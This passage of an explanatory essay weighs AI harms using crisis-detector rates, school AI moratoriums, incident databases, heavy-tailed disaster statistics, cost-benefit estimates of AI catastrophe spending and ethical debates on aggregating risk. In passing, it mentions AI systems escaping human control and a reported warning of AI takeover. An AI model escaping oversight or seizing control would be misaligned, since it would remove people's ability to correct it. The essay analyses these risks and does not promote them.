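Whether 6% is good enough depends on how much harm an unneeded intervention does, just as the treatment threshold depends on a treatment's side effects. For each user the detector correctly identifies as being in crisis, it wrongly flags about 16 others. Showing all 17 a helpline number is probably worthwhile, because an unnecessary number does little harm, but sending the police to 17 homes would be hard to justify.

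A detector also limits how many undesired answers a company can prevent. If the detector finds 90% of users in crisis, the company has to cut undesired answers to those users by 72% to match a 65% cut for everyone. If the detector finds only half of them, the company cannot match the 65% cut even by giving those users perfect answers.

However, the update also relies on the model detecting that a user is in distress. The model can overlook someone who hides their symptoms or give a helpline number to a novelist writing about suicide. The update's advantage is that the model can reconsider its judgment with every message, using the whole conversation, without OpenAI having to label the person as high-risk. Redirecting or restricting particular users makes more sense as an additional safeguard, especially where the default model still performs badly.

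### What a blanket ban may cost

A measure that applies to a whole population can also do harm by removing benefits. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted AI for a year. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), New York's moratorium bars nearly 600,000 children, from preschool to eighth grade, from using generative AI in school. Up to 50,000 high school students can use selected tools in supervised trials.

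Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Previously, students could use approved tools if they were at least 13, had completed training in responsible use and had reviewed the district's policy, according to K-12 Dive.

What students lose depends on how they would have used AI. In a November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University found strong evidence about cause and effect in only 52 of the 1,686 papers they had collected. Those 52 suggested that AI was more likely to help when students used it to understand new material than when it did their work for them, though neither use had consistent effects.

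In one study, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of what they had learned. In another, American college students wrote better essays with AI, but those who had mainly used it for drafting lost this advantage when they later wrote without it. But in two other studies, American college students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests taken without AI. Several other studies found that AI tutors and hints were no better than ordinary materials.

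A ban stops both harmful and helpful uses. Suppose 60% of students would let a chatbot do their work and score two points lower on a test, while 40% would study with it and score three points higher. These effects cancel out, so a ban would leave the average score unchanged, though it would help most students and hold back the rest. A rule that allowed only study tools could do better than either a ban or no rule.

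A ban may also fail to prevent the most harmful use. The Los Angeles policy applies to district devices, so students can still use their own phones to have a chatbot write their homework. But teachers can no longer use district devices to show students how to study with a chatbot.

Students who rely on AI to take part in lessons may lose the most from restrictions on it. Education Week (2026) points out that some translation and read-aloud tools now contain generative AI. New York City's rule applies to nearly everyone, but *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains that students with disabilities and those learning English can keep the tools they need.

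Rose's standard of proof for added remedies gives the bans some support, since AI tools are a recent addition to classrooms. Walker and colleagues found only five new studies of AI tools for students in American schools, and no evidence on whether learning gains last. If the benefits are this uncertain, students may lose little from a one-year pause. But the studies are too few to show that students would lose nothing, and many took place in universities.

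New York has asked a group of parents, teachers, students and experts to report on its policy in April 2027. The group will struggle to measure the effect, because the moratorium began for all the younger children at once. It will have to compare them with children in other districts, who may differ in many other ways, or with children in earlier years. If the city had started the moratorium in a random half of its schools, it could have compared the two halves.

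### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect individual reports of harm, whereas the studies above began with a known number of users, conversations or answers. Grey and Segerie report that the AI Incident Database has documented more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, including crashes by self-driving cars, biased decisions about jobs and loans, leaks of personal data and targeted misinformation.

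Such a database can show that a type of failure has happened, and sometimes how it happened. Doctors' reports of unexpected side effects do the same for medicines. A single well-documented case can be reason enough for a company to check its own product for the same fault.

The database cannot show how common a failure is, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report. At the rate in Anthropic's study, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 1,000 conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs about every 20 minutes. Few of these would be reported, since the user may be pleased with the conversation and nobody else sees it. By contrast, journalists will probably cover a fatal crash.

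A count of incidents also doesn't account for how many people use AI. If reports double while the number of users triples, the rate per user has fallen by a third. Reports can also increase because journalists become more interested in AI. Whether the total rises or stays stable, it is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

The total also doesn't reflect severity. A year with 99 wrong answers and one death has the same number of incidents as a year with 90 wrong answers and ten deaths. One entry may concern a single person or a hiring system that rejected thousands. Grey and Segerie estimate that AI has harmed anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. To compare years, researchers would need to record how many people each incident affected and how badly, then weight the harms as gambling researchers did.

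Discrimination and fraud are especially easy to miss. A rejected job applicant cannot see how hiring software ranked everyone else, so an auditor needs every applicant's records to find out whether it treated one group worse. A scam victim may not know whether AI wrote the messages. Even if it did, the scammer might have succeeded without it, so the total stolen in scams that used AI would overstate how much AI had added to fraud.

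## How much weight should extreme scenarios get?

Most deaths from wars and epidemics come from a few of the largest ones, so counting these events without considering their severity would be badly misleading. If AI's harms follow the same pattern, most of the expected harm could come from events that have not happened yet.

### When the largest events cause most of the harm

A distribution of event sizes has a heavy tail when the largest events make up much of the total. Human height does not have a heavy tail, since the tallest 1% of adults contribute barely more than 1% of all adults' combined height. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines an America where height has a heavy tail but the same average. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State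 Building.

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, or power law. It has a smallest size, m, and an exponent, α. The share of harm that comes from the largest events follows in four steps:

1. The fraction of events larger than a size x is q = (m/x)^α.
2. To get the harm from those events, multiply each size by its frequency and add up the results. If α is above 1, the sum is proportional to x^(1−α).
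3. The same sum for all events is proportional to m^(1−α). Dividing the first sum by the second gives (m/x)^(α−1).
4. Step 1 implies that m/x = q^(1/α), so:

share of harm from the largest fraction q = q^(1−1/α)

| α | How much rarer events become when the size threshold rises tenfold | Share of harm from the largest 10% | Share of harm from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times | 22% | 5% |
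| 2 | 100 times | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 13 times | 81% | 66% |

The formula fails when α is 1 or less. If α is below 1, events ten times as large are less than ten times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more harm than the step before. The total and the average then have no limit.

### What the records of wars, attacks and epidemics show

Several researchers have fitted power laws to historical disasters. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses a database of 13,274 deadly attacks. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, and *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues,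 2021) measures epidemics by deaths per year as a share of the world's population. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) covers natural disasters as well as wars. Some of these works report the exponent as α + 1 or 1/α, so the table converts them all to α.

| Events | Source | α |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | Clauset and Woodard | 1.4 |
| Epidemics, 1600–1945 | Marani and colleagues | 0.71 |
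| Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 |
| Storms | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.65 |
| Epidemics, 429 BC–2020 | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.62 |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | Clauset | 0.53 |
| Earthquakes | *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | 0.51 |

Only terrorism has an α above 1. For attacks with at least ten deaths, where the power law fits, the formula implies that the deadliest 1% cause about 27% of the deaths. The other α values imply an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no event can kill more people than are alive.

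Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale of deaths so that a toll equal to the world's population becomes infinite, while the tolls seen so far hardly change. They fitted the distribution on that scale and then converted it back. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, this method raised the average from 13.9 million deaths to 20.1 million. For large conflicts, with deaths scaled up to today's population, it raised the average from 18 million to 37 million. An average of past events is usually too low when the tail is heavy, since the record is unlikely to include the largest events.

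The answer can depend heavily on events without precedent. Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5 and disasters range from 1,000 deaths to 8 billion. The largest 1% then cause about 97% of the deaths, and disasters that kill more than 2 billion people account for half of all expected deaths. The deadliest epidemic on record, the Black Death, killed about 140 million, so we cannot check this part of the distribution against historical data.

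Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, disputed that epidemic deaths follow a power law. The data are patchy, with only one recorded epidemic between 735 and 1485, and a log-normal distribution fits them equally well. Epidemics that Corral simulated from a log-normal distribution were indistinguishable from the real ones. A log-normal distribution has a finite average, so Cirillo and Taleb's apparently infinite risk may come from their choice of curve.

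But this matters less for the concentration of harm than it seems, because a few epidemics cause most of the deaths on either account. Corral's fitted curve has a standard deviation, s, of 3.6 on the logarithmic scale, compared with at most 1.43 for the diseases and injuries discussed earlier. In a log-normal distribution with that spread, the largest 1% of epidemics cause about 90% of the deaths, or about three quarters if the curve stops at the world's population.

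The main dispute about wars is whether they have become less dangerous since 1945. A war with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the danger never changed, 62% had a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The peace would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years is 43%. Clauset did not rule out a modest improvement, but *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) still describes claims of a lasting decline as controversial.

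Clauset and colleagues also explain how wars get so large. From one year to the next, fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. A few such increases in a row turn a small war into an enormous one. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. Epidemics also grow by multiplication, because each infected person can infect several others. Pandemics that someone caused with AI would spread the same way, so their sizes would presumably have a heavy tail too. Nobody knows whether the harm from AI systems that escape human control would also have one.

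### Why AI catastrophe has no such record

Small events can help predict large ones if the same process produces both. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack. From the other attacks, Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007, so an attack of that size was not extremely unlikely. The range is wide partly because other curves fit the data as well as a power law does. Their reply to critics, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), suggests that much smaller attacks may be enough to estimate the odds of large ones.

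Astronomers can do something similar for asteroids. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones.

We have neither enough data on past harm nor the physics to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about. Even a long record can go out of date. Marani and colleagues estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once in 91 years at the rate of new outbreaks around that time,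 but once in 400 years at the 2000–2019 rate. If that rate tripled, the interval would fall to 127 years.

The low death toll from AI so far is weak evidence that AI is safe. Cirillo and Taleb criticise officials who compare deaths from pandemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, because deaths from accidents, unlike those from pandemics, cannot suddenly multiply a thousandfold. Their warning applies to AI only if AI can cause disasters whose death tolls can grow that suddenly, and statistics on wars and epidemics cannot establish that it can.

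### How small a reduction in risk is enough?

Suppose one programme is certain to save 1,000 lives and another makes a disaster less likely. They have the same expected benefit when:

reduction in the disaster's probability × deaths in the disaster = 1,000

To save 1,000 lives in expectation, a programme to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people has to reduce the disaster's probability by 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, a reduction of 1 in 8 million is enough.

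This is the simplest argument for giving extreme scenarios a lot of weight, because cutting the risk by 1 in 8 million sounds easy. But nobody could detect a reduction that small. If the chance of the disaster was 1%, the programme would have to lower it to 0.9999875%. A side effect might also raise the risk by more than this, for example if a safety project helped developers build more capable systems sooner.

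### Can expected harm be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem," presented in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), implies that under certain conditions society should pay almost any price to insure against a catastrophe, even a very improbable one.

The argument assumes that an extra pound is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit as their income approaches zero. It also assumes that the probability of ruin falls only slowly as the ruin gets worse, because people have little evidence about extreme outcomes. Suppose that each halving of income makes an extra pound four times as valuable but is half as likely as the halving before. Each step then adds twice as much as the last to the expected value of a pound saved for the future, so the total grows without limit.

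*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) links this theorem to the apparently infinite averages for wars and pandemics. Both averages appear infinite because they come from extending a curve far beyond anything observed.

William Nordhaus, another economist, objected in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. People do not give up nearly everything to avoid a tiny risk of death, so the value of avoiding ruin must have a limit. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that, with such a limit, people would not necessarily pay more to avoid a heavy-tailed risk than a thin-tailed one.

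Weitzman agreed that a limit makes the answer finite, but said the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is, which nobody knows. This is a good reason to distrust precise calculations about catastrophes, but it does not show that preventing them deserves unlimited money. Two analyses of catastrophic risk avoid the problem by putting an ordinary price on each death.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

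Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of at least 17% over the century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the danger is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would then be about 1% per decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

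They value each death prevented with the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people will pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million. The rest of the argument is arithmetic:

1. A ten-year programme of measures against all three dangers would cost the United States less than $400 billion.
2. It would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
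3. At least five ninths of people would die in the catastrophe, so among 330 million Americans the programme would save 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit comes at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes the test even if only their interests count. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

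The argument depends mostly on its second step, in which Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine 1,000 versions of the world and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is a judgement about plausibility, not a measurement. On their figures, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.062 percentage points, so the true reduction could be more than a third smaller than the one in 1,000 they assume without changing their conclusion.

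AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion of this money, and most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics. The pandemic measures are easier to justify because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have come about once a century. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. There is no comparable record for AI. If a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is valued at $646 billion, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself by reducing the risk by about 1 in 65,000. If Ord's estimate is right, that is about 0.15% of the AI risk in a decade.

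### How much of GDP?

In the introduction to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones points out that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the money eliminated the risk.

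Jones then built a model in which spending can remove only part of the risk. Its baseline assumptions are that the chance of extinction is 1% over about ten years and that spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
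|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, typically because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

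These figures are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year as a cost. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar buys a reduction in risk worth about 40 cents. The best amount to spend in the baseline case is then zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.5% or the money is more effective. The simulations use the same equation.

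So Jones's simple calculation shows that removing a 1% risk would be worth a great deal, but not that any available programme is worth its price. Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic than Jones about how far spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, their $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's GDP, would lower the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what they assume. The first projects might well be unusually effective, since funders can begin with the cheapest and most promising ones, but nobody has measured how much any of them reduces the risk.

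### How likely do people think an AI catastrophe is?

Most estimates come from asking people, because there is no historical record. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers. Jones reports that the researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

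Some researchers have recently made more alarming statements. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, though Hubinger considered current models low-risk. Forbes Australia reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at a public lecture in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano gave no number, and a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

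The last column below shows how much of each estimated risk a programme would have to remove to match saving 1,000 lives for certain, if the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome and period | Estimate | Share of the risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1 in 30,000 |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1 in 240,000 |
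| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Existential risk, period varies | 5% or 10% | 1 in 400,000 or 800,000 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 1 in 800,000 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Above 10% | Less than 1 in 800,000 |

The differences are even larger than they look, because the estimates cover different periods. If the superforecasters' 0.38% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.05% per decade, roughly a two-hundredth of Hubinger's figure. Some of this gap may be because the tournament took place before most of today's AI systems existed.

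The gap between the estimates matters less than its size suggests for the comparison with 1,000 lives, because even on the superforecasters' estimate, removing a tiny share of the risk would save that many lives in expectation. The conclusion changes only at much lower probabilities. If the risk is one in a million, the programme has to remove an eighth of it to save 1,000 lives in expectation. If the risk is one in 10 million, removing all of it would save only 800.

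### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction. They describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A scientist can calculate a probability from a reliable theory, but there is no such theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third way is personal judgement, and in the forecasting tournament the forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government needs to give people a better explanation than that when it restricts their freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models.

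A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. This forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Yet showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Under the first rule, there is also no limit to the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are also too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting.

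These are good reasons not to treat 3% or 10% as a measurement, but they do not show that the true figure is close to zero. The same objections apply to an estimate of one in a million, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence, but argues that policymakers can use tools for handling uncertainty besides asking experts for probabilities.

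Policymakers can manage with a less precise estimate of the risk if they start from a specific decision. On Shulman and Thornley's values, an official deciding whether to spend $10 billion on AI safety only has to judge whether the money would reduce the risk by more than 1 in 65,000. The official can do that without choosing between estimates of 0.38% and 10%. This is still a judgement, but it is about a particular programme, whose staff can explain what they would do and which failures it would prevent. The approach works less well for a burdensome restriction, such as a ban on open models, because the restriction would have to reduce the risk by more to be justified, and the people it burdens can reasonably ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help even if the existential risk were negligible.

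### What if the danger never goes away?

The philosopher David Thorstad made a different objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He argued that a high risk of extinction makes a long future unlikely, which lowers the value of reducing that risk. People who expect a high risk often consider reducing it enormously valuable because humanity could have a very long future.

In a simple version of the argument, each century of human life has the same value, v, and every century has the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Lowering this century's risk by an amount d is therefore worth:

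d × v/r

If extinction risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth only five centuries, because extinction is likely soon afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth 0.005 centuries. If the risk is 0.1% per century, survival is worth 1,000 centuries and the same reduction is worth one century, or 200 times as much. Eliminating all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century in either case.

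The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is again worth 1,000 centuries, so reducing the present risk is very valuable. The risk could fall like this if people learned to build safe AI and then used it to protect themselves from other dangers. Thorstad answered that the risk would have to fall soon and stay extremely low, and that people who make this argument need to show why it would. Another reply is that later centuries might be worth more than this one, because they could have more people or better lives.

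Thorstad's objection hardly affects the calculations by Shulman and Thornley or Jones, which count people alive today. A constant 20% risk per century would take less than two years off the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left to live. It would reduce the value of saving that person by about 4%, but could reduce the value of humanity's long-term future by a factor of hundreds.

### Should tiny probabilities decide?

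Expected harm can also give strange results when the stakes have no limit. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of allowing a million trillion trillion future people to live. Its expected benefit is a million lives, so it ranks above a programme that is certain to save 1,000. Someone could justify almost any project by imagining a large enough future, and no evidence could settle whether a probability that small was right.

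Counting only people alive today removes most of this problem. With 8 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's argument also relies on much larger probabilities. Their programme would lower each American's risk of death over the decade by about 1 in 1,800, and governments regularly pay for road safety measures that reduce each person's risk by less.

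A government could instead ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This would keep it from funding absurd projects, but the result would depend on how it grouped its decisions. If 1,000 safety projects each reduced the chance of human extinction by 1 in 8 million, each would fall below the threshold and get no money, even though together they would reduce the chance by 1 in 8,000, which is equivalent to saving a million lives. A threshold therefore makes more sense for a government's whole programme on a danger than for each project within it.

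## Can many small harms outweigh a small chance of disaster?

In their case for preventing catastrophes, Shulman and Thornley add up small changes in risk across hundreds of millions of people. Philosophers call this aggregation and disagree about when it is legitimate. They ask whether many minor harms can outweigh one death, and whether many small risks of death can outweigh a large risk to one person. People often confuse these two questions.

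*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Most people would save Ann, however many others would get headaches.

Rose's population strategy raises this question about risks. *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks* (Kelleher, 2013) discusses an example by the philosopher Norman Daniels. Five tablets can go either to Alice, who will die without all five, or to five other people, who need one each and otherwise each have a 1 in 5 chance of dying. Either choice saves one life in expectation, but Alice's risk is five times as high as anyone else's.

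A chatbot that gives millions of students a wrong homework answer causes many minor harms but no deaths. If its medical advice gives each of millions of users a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a few of them will probably die.

### When may we add harms together?

On a fully aggregative view, we add up the harms on each side and prevent the larger total. Enough headaches are then always worse than a death, even if it takes more than a billion. On a non-aggregative view, we compare people one at a time and help whoever has the most to lose. This puts one person's life ahead of any number of headaches, but it also means saving one life rather than preventing a million cases of paraplegia, which few people accept.

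Limited aggregation is a compromise that adds up lesser harms only if each one is comparable to the greater harm, so many cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, notes that this view fits most people's intuitions in simple cases but has severe problems with risk and repeated choices.

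In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) gives two reasons for refusing to add up many people's headaches to outweigh one person's death. Nobody suffers the combined pain of a million headaches, and it seems disrespectful to a dying person to count headaches against their life.

Limited aggregation needs a way to decide which harms are comparable. Curran uses a test from Alex Voorhoeve, under which a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if a person is morally allowed to avoid the smaller harm rather than spare a stranger the larger one. We may refuse to save a stranger's life if it would leave us paraplegic, but not if it would only give us a headache, so headaches don't count against deaths.

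Curran then applies the test to risk, using an example in which Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. It would be wrong of him to stay where he is just because of the very small chance that a car will kill him. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death is like a headache, too slight to count against someone else's nearly certain death.

### Is a tiny risk of death like a headache?

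Kelleher disagrees and defends population-wide prevention even when the same money could treat people who are already dying, as long as prevention saves more lives. One argument for this view comes from the philosopher Tony Hope, who imagined a trapped miner. In a party of 100 rescuers, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. In a party of 100,000, the risk falls to 1 in 10,000, so every rescuer would prefer the larger party. But about ten rescuers in the larger party would die to save one miner. Hope thought the tiny individual risks distract us from these deaths.

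Kelleher finds this argument incomplete because the rescuers take on a new risk, whereas a health service that pays for treatment instead of prevention leaves people with a risk they already had. Kelleher's own example avoids this problem. One automated gun is about to shoot a prisoner. Another will shoot one of 1,000 prisoners, chosen at random. There is time to stop only one gun. The lone prisoner's risk is 1,000 times as high as anyone else's, but Kelleher sees no moral reason to stop that gun rather than the other, since each would kill one person.

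Kelleher is unsure how far to trust this intuition, but points out that other philosophers also favor prevention when it saves more lives, for different reasons. Daniels would save Alice when each choice saves one life in expectation, but suggests that her higher risk may only be enough to break a tie. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argue that someone who dies later for lack of prevention is just as real as today's patient.

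An AI catastrophe is more like a third gun, which is not in Kelleher's example. This gun has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting all 1,000 prisoners, and otherwise it does not fire. Each prisoner's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same as with the random gun. But anyone who lets the lone prisoner die to stop this gun will probably save nobody.

### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism is the best-known theory that does not add up harms to different people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right only if we can justify it to each person, using principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle because of what it does to them, but not because it lowers total well-being, so the decision depends on the strongest individual complaint.

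When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists disagree about what counts as a complaint. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before the act, while ex post contractualists consider what will happen to someone, even if nobody can yet tell who it will be.

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante version with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive a vaccine. The table uses Rüger's scale of well-being, on which death is 0, life with a paralysed leg is 8 and full health is 10.

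| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Saves every child but paralyses one of their legs | Gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 |
| Each child's expected well-being | 8 | 9.99 |
| Well-being of the worst-off child afterwards | 8 | 0 |
| Who would choose it | Ex post contractualists | Ex ante contractualists |

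If only one child were ill, we would choose vaccine B for that child's sake. Frick argues that the same reasoning applies to each of the million, so we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child. An ex post contractualist replies that some children will almost certainly die, and that each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Full aggregation also favours vaccine B, by 9.99 million points to 8 million, because when everyone has the same prospects, the option with the best prospects for one person also has the highest total.

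Ex ante contractualists would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whom doctors could already name. Rüger objects that this gives too much weight to what we happen to know. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of stronger glass, and makes us choose whether he shoots at the one or the 25. If he shoots at the ordinary box, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the other 25, he will disfigure the people inside and lower each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5.

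Contractualists agree that we should save Zeta if we can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is higher if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62) than if he shoots at the others (9.52). Ex ante contractualists should then let him shoot at the ordinary box, even though this will kill someone. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter morally whether the boxes are opaque.

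In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) proposes a version that avoids this result. If facts about the world already determine who will die, that person's complaint counts in full, even if nobody knows who it is. Zeta is already in the ordinary box, so we should save Zeta. But if a truly random process will choose the victim, as a roulette wheel might, Steuwer counts only each person's small chance of dying.

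John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, traces the difficulty to two plausible principles that the prevention paradox brings into conflict: that we should save the greater number and that we should save those most at risk. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many of these cases but perhaps not all, so it may be only part of an ethics of risk.

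In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's population strategy. Afterwards the speaker complained that a friend had been fined for driving at just over 80 on the motorway, and asked why anyone bothered with such drivers rather than boy racers. The reasoning behind Rose's strategy answers that question, because many drivers who each pose a small risk may cause more harm in total than a few who each pose a large one.

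Thompson (2016), in *Rose's Prevention Paradox*, argues that other solutions overlook who bears the burdens. Many population measures burden the same people they benefit. A seat belt, for instance, inconveniences the driver it protects. Because this trade-off falls within each person's life, Thompson argues that a government can sometimes justify not acting.

Thompson's argument would apply to a chatbot that refused to discuss medicines, because the same users would lose advice and gain protection. But it does not settle whether to protect the public or treat particular patients, because one group would gain and another would lose.

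### Curran's argument about the far future

Longtermists believe that we should often give priority to improving the very distant future, because so many people could live then. Curran cites an estimate of at least 100 trillion. She argues that people who refuse to add up small claims should reject most of these efforts, even if future people have the same kind of claim on us as people alive today. Her argument has six steps:

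1. We cannot reliably control the distant future, so most efforts to improve it change each future person's prospects only slightly.
2. The strength of a person's claim depends on how much an effort improves that person's prospects (ex ante), or on how much it lowers the probability of the harm (ex post).
3. Each future person's claim is therefore very weak.
4. Very weak claims cannot together outweigh a strong one, under either non-aggregation or limited aggregation.
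5. The same money could meet strong claims, for example by curing people who would otherwise die.
6. We should therefore spend it on them, however many future people there may be.

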